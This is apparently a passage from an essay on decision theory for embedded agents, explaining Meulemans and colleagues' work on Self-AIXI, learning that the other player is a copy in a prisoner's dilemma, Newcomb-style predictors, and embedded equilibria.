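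A grain of truth is hard to secure because the agent's hypotheses must include an agent that chooses as it does, and how it chooses depends on those hypotheses. Adding the missing hypothesis changes how the agent chooses, which may require yet another hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with idealised mathematical constructions, including a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypotheses can use. They prove that this predictor exists, but it is a theoretical standard, not software that a company could run.

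Catt and colleagues introduced this agent's forerunner, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and favours simple ones. Self-AIXI predicts its own future acts and picks the act that looks best if it then behaves as predicted. According to Meulemans and colleagues, it keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its one-boxing would therefore be evidence about its policy but not about the voucher.

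### Learning that the other player is a copy

In Meulemans and colleagues' clearest example, two identical embedded agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agents do not know that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other running the same policy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently.

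Let c be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy. Cooperating gains 1 if the other is a copy, because both then get 2 instead of 1, and loses 1 if it is not. The agent therefore cooperates when c is above one half. Suppose α is 0.1, so both defect at first. Each round in which they act alike makes the copy hypothesis more likely. If a randomly drawn policy had only a 1 in 16 chance of defecting in all of the first four rounds, then after those rounds c is

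0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/16) = 0.64

If the corresponding chance for three rounds was 1 in 8, c was still only 0.47 one round earlier. So the agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. With a small enough α they would defect forever, because some of the policies they consider always defect, and joint defection never rules those out.

The agent's behaviour therefore depends largely on its starting weights. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an embedded agent's initial beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They defend linked beliefs on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two different programs. That is a good reason to take copies seriously as a hypothesis, but it does not show that an agent should use its act as evidence about them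 when it chooses. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that considers the same possible universes could follow CDT by not updating on its own acts while planning. They prefer EDT because it opens new routes to cooperation and because present-day predictive models estimate conditional probabilities. They do not pursue functional decision theory, which they consider hard to formalise in their setting.

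The same reasoning applies to a Newcomb predictor, but the threshold is much lower. Let c be the agent's probability that the supplier runs an exact copy of it, and suppose the forecast is otherwise unrelated to the act. One-boxing then gains c × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so the embedded agent leaves the rebate when c exceeds 0.001.

An embedded agent remembers its whole history, so when a supplier only trains on the log, the agent already knows the orders used for training. If it also knows how the supplier trains its model, it can work out Monday's forecast before it acts on Tuesday. Its act then gives it no further evidence about the voucher, and it takes both boxes for the same reason as the philosophy student who knows what philosophy students do. A real program would rarely have the memory or computing power for this, so its act could remain informative. If the supplier retrains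 on new orders too, an embedded agent that values later deals also has the ordinary causal reason to leave the rebate.

### Beliefs about acts the agent never takes

Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* to describe where such agents end up. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match the true probabilities of what happens. In the ε-version, the beliefs only have to be within a small distance ε of the true probabilities. Embedded agents in a repeated game almost surely reach this ε-version, for any positive ε, if they have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, all see every act, and know their own payoffs.

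The agents' beliefs have to match what happens, but what would have happened is another matter. Suppose the purchasing agent always leaves the rebate and always finds the voucher full. Two sets of beliefs fit this record perfectly:

- With probability 1 − δ the agent one-boxes and the voucher is full, and with probability δ it two-boxes and the voucher is empty.
- With probability 1 − δ the agent one-boxes and the voucher is full, and with probability δ it two-boxes and the voucher is full.

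As δ shrinks towards zero, the probability of one-boxing with a full voucher approaches one under both sets of beliefs. But taking both boxes is worth $1,000 under the first set and $1,001,000 under the second. An agent with the first set therefore keeps one-boxing and never finds out whether it was right about taking both, while an agent with the second takes both boxes at the next opportunity. Meulemans and colleagues use beliefs of the first kind to show that mutual cooperation between twins can be an equilibrium. They define the value of an act with probability zero as the limit of its values as its probability approaches zero, but this definition doesn't determine which of the two sets to use.

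So an agent's belief about an act it never takes can go uncorrected. In more general environments, where agents see only part of what happens and have to learn what brings reward, this problem also affects ordinary Bayesian agents. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of an agent convinced that any departure from its present policy would be disastrous. It never departs, so nothing contradicts the conviction, even if another policy would bring far more reward. The grain of uncertainty does not help, because an agent's model can give an act a positive probability without the agent ever performing it.

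The agent could test the belief by experimenting, but the result depends on how the supplier predicts. If the supplier runs a copy of the agent with the same random numbers, the copy experiments on the same occasion, and the agent finds the voucher empty when it takes both. If the supplier knows only the agent's policy, the voucher will usually be full when the agent experiments, but as with epsilon-exploration, a full voucher does not show what a regular two-boxer would earn.

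Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which agents judge departures from their policies using a probability distribution over the ways those policies might depend on one another, rather than their private beliefs. This distribution has to come from outside the theory. A designer who makes an agent play against copies of itself could supply one, as could a biologist who knows how closely two animals are related. For a purchasing agent that always one-boxes, the distribution would have to specify how likely the voucher is to be full if the agent takes both boxes, which is the probability that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.
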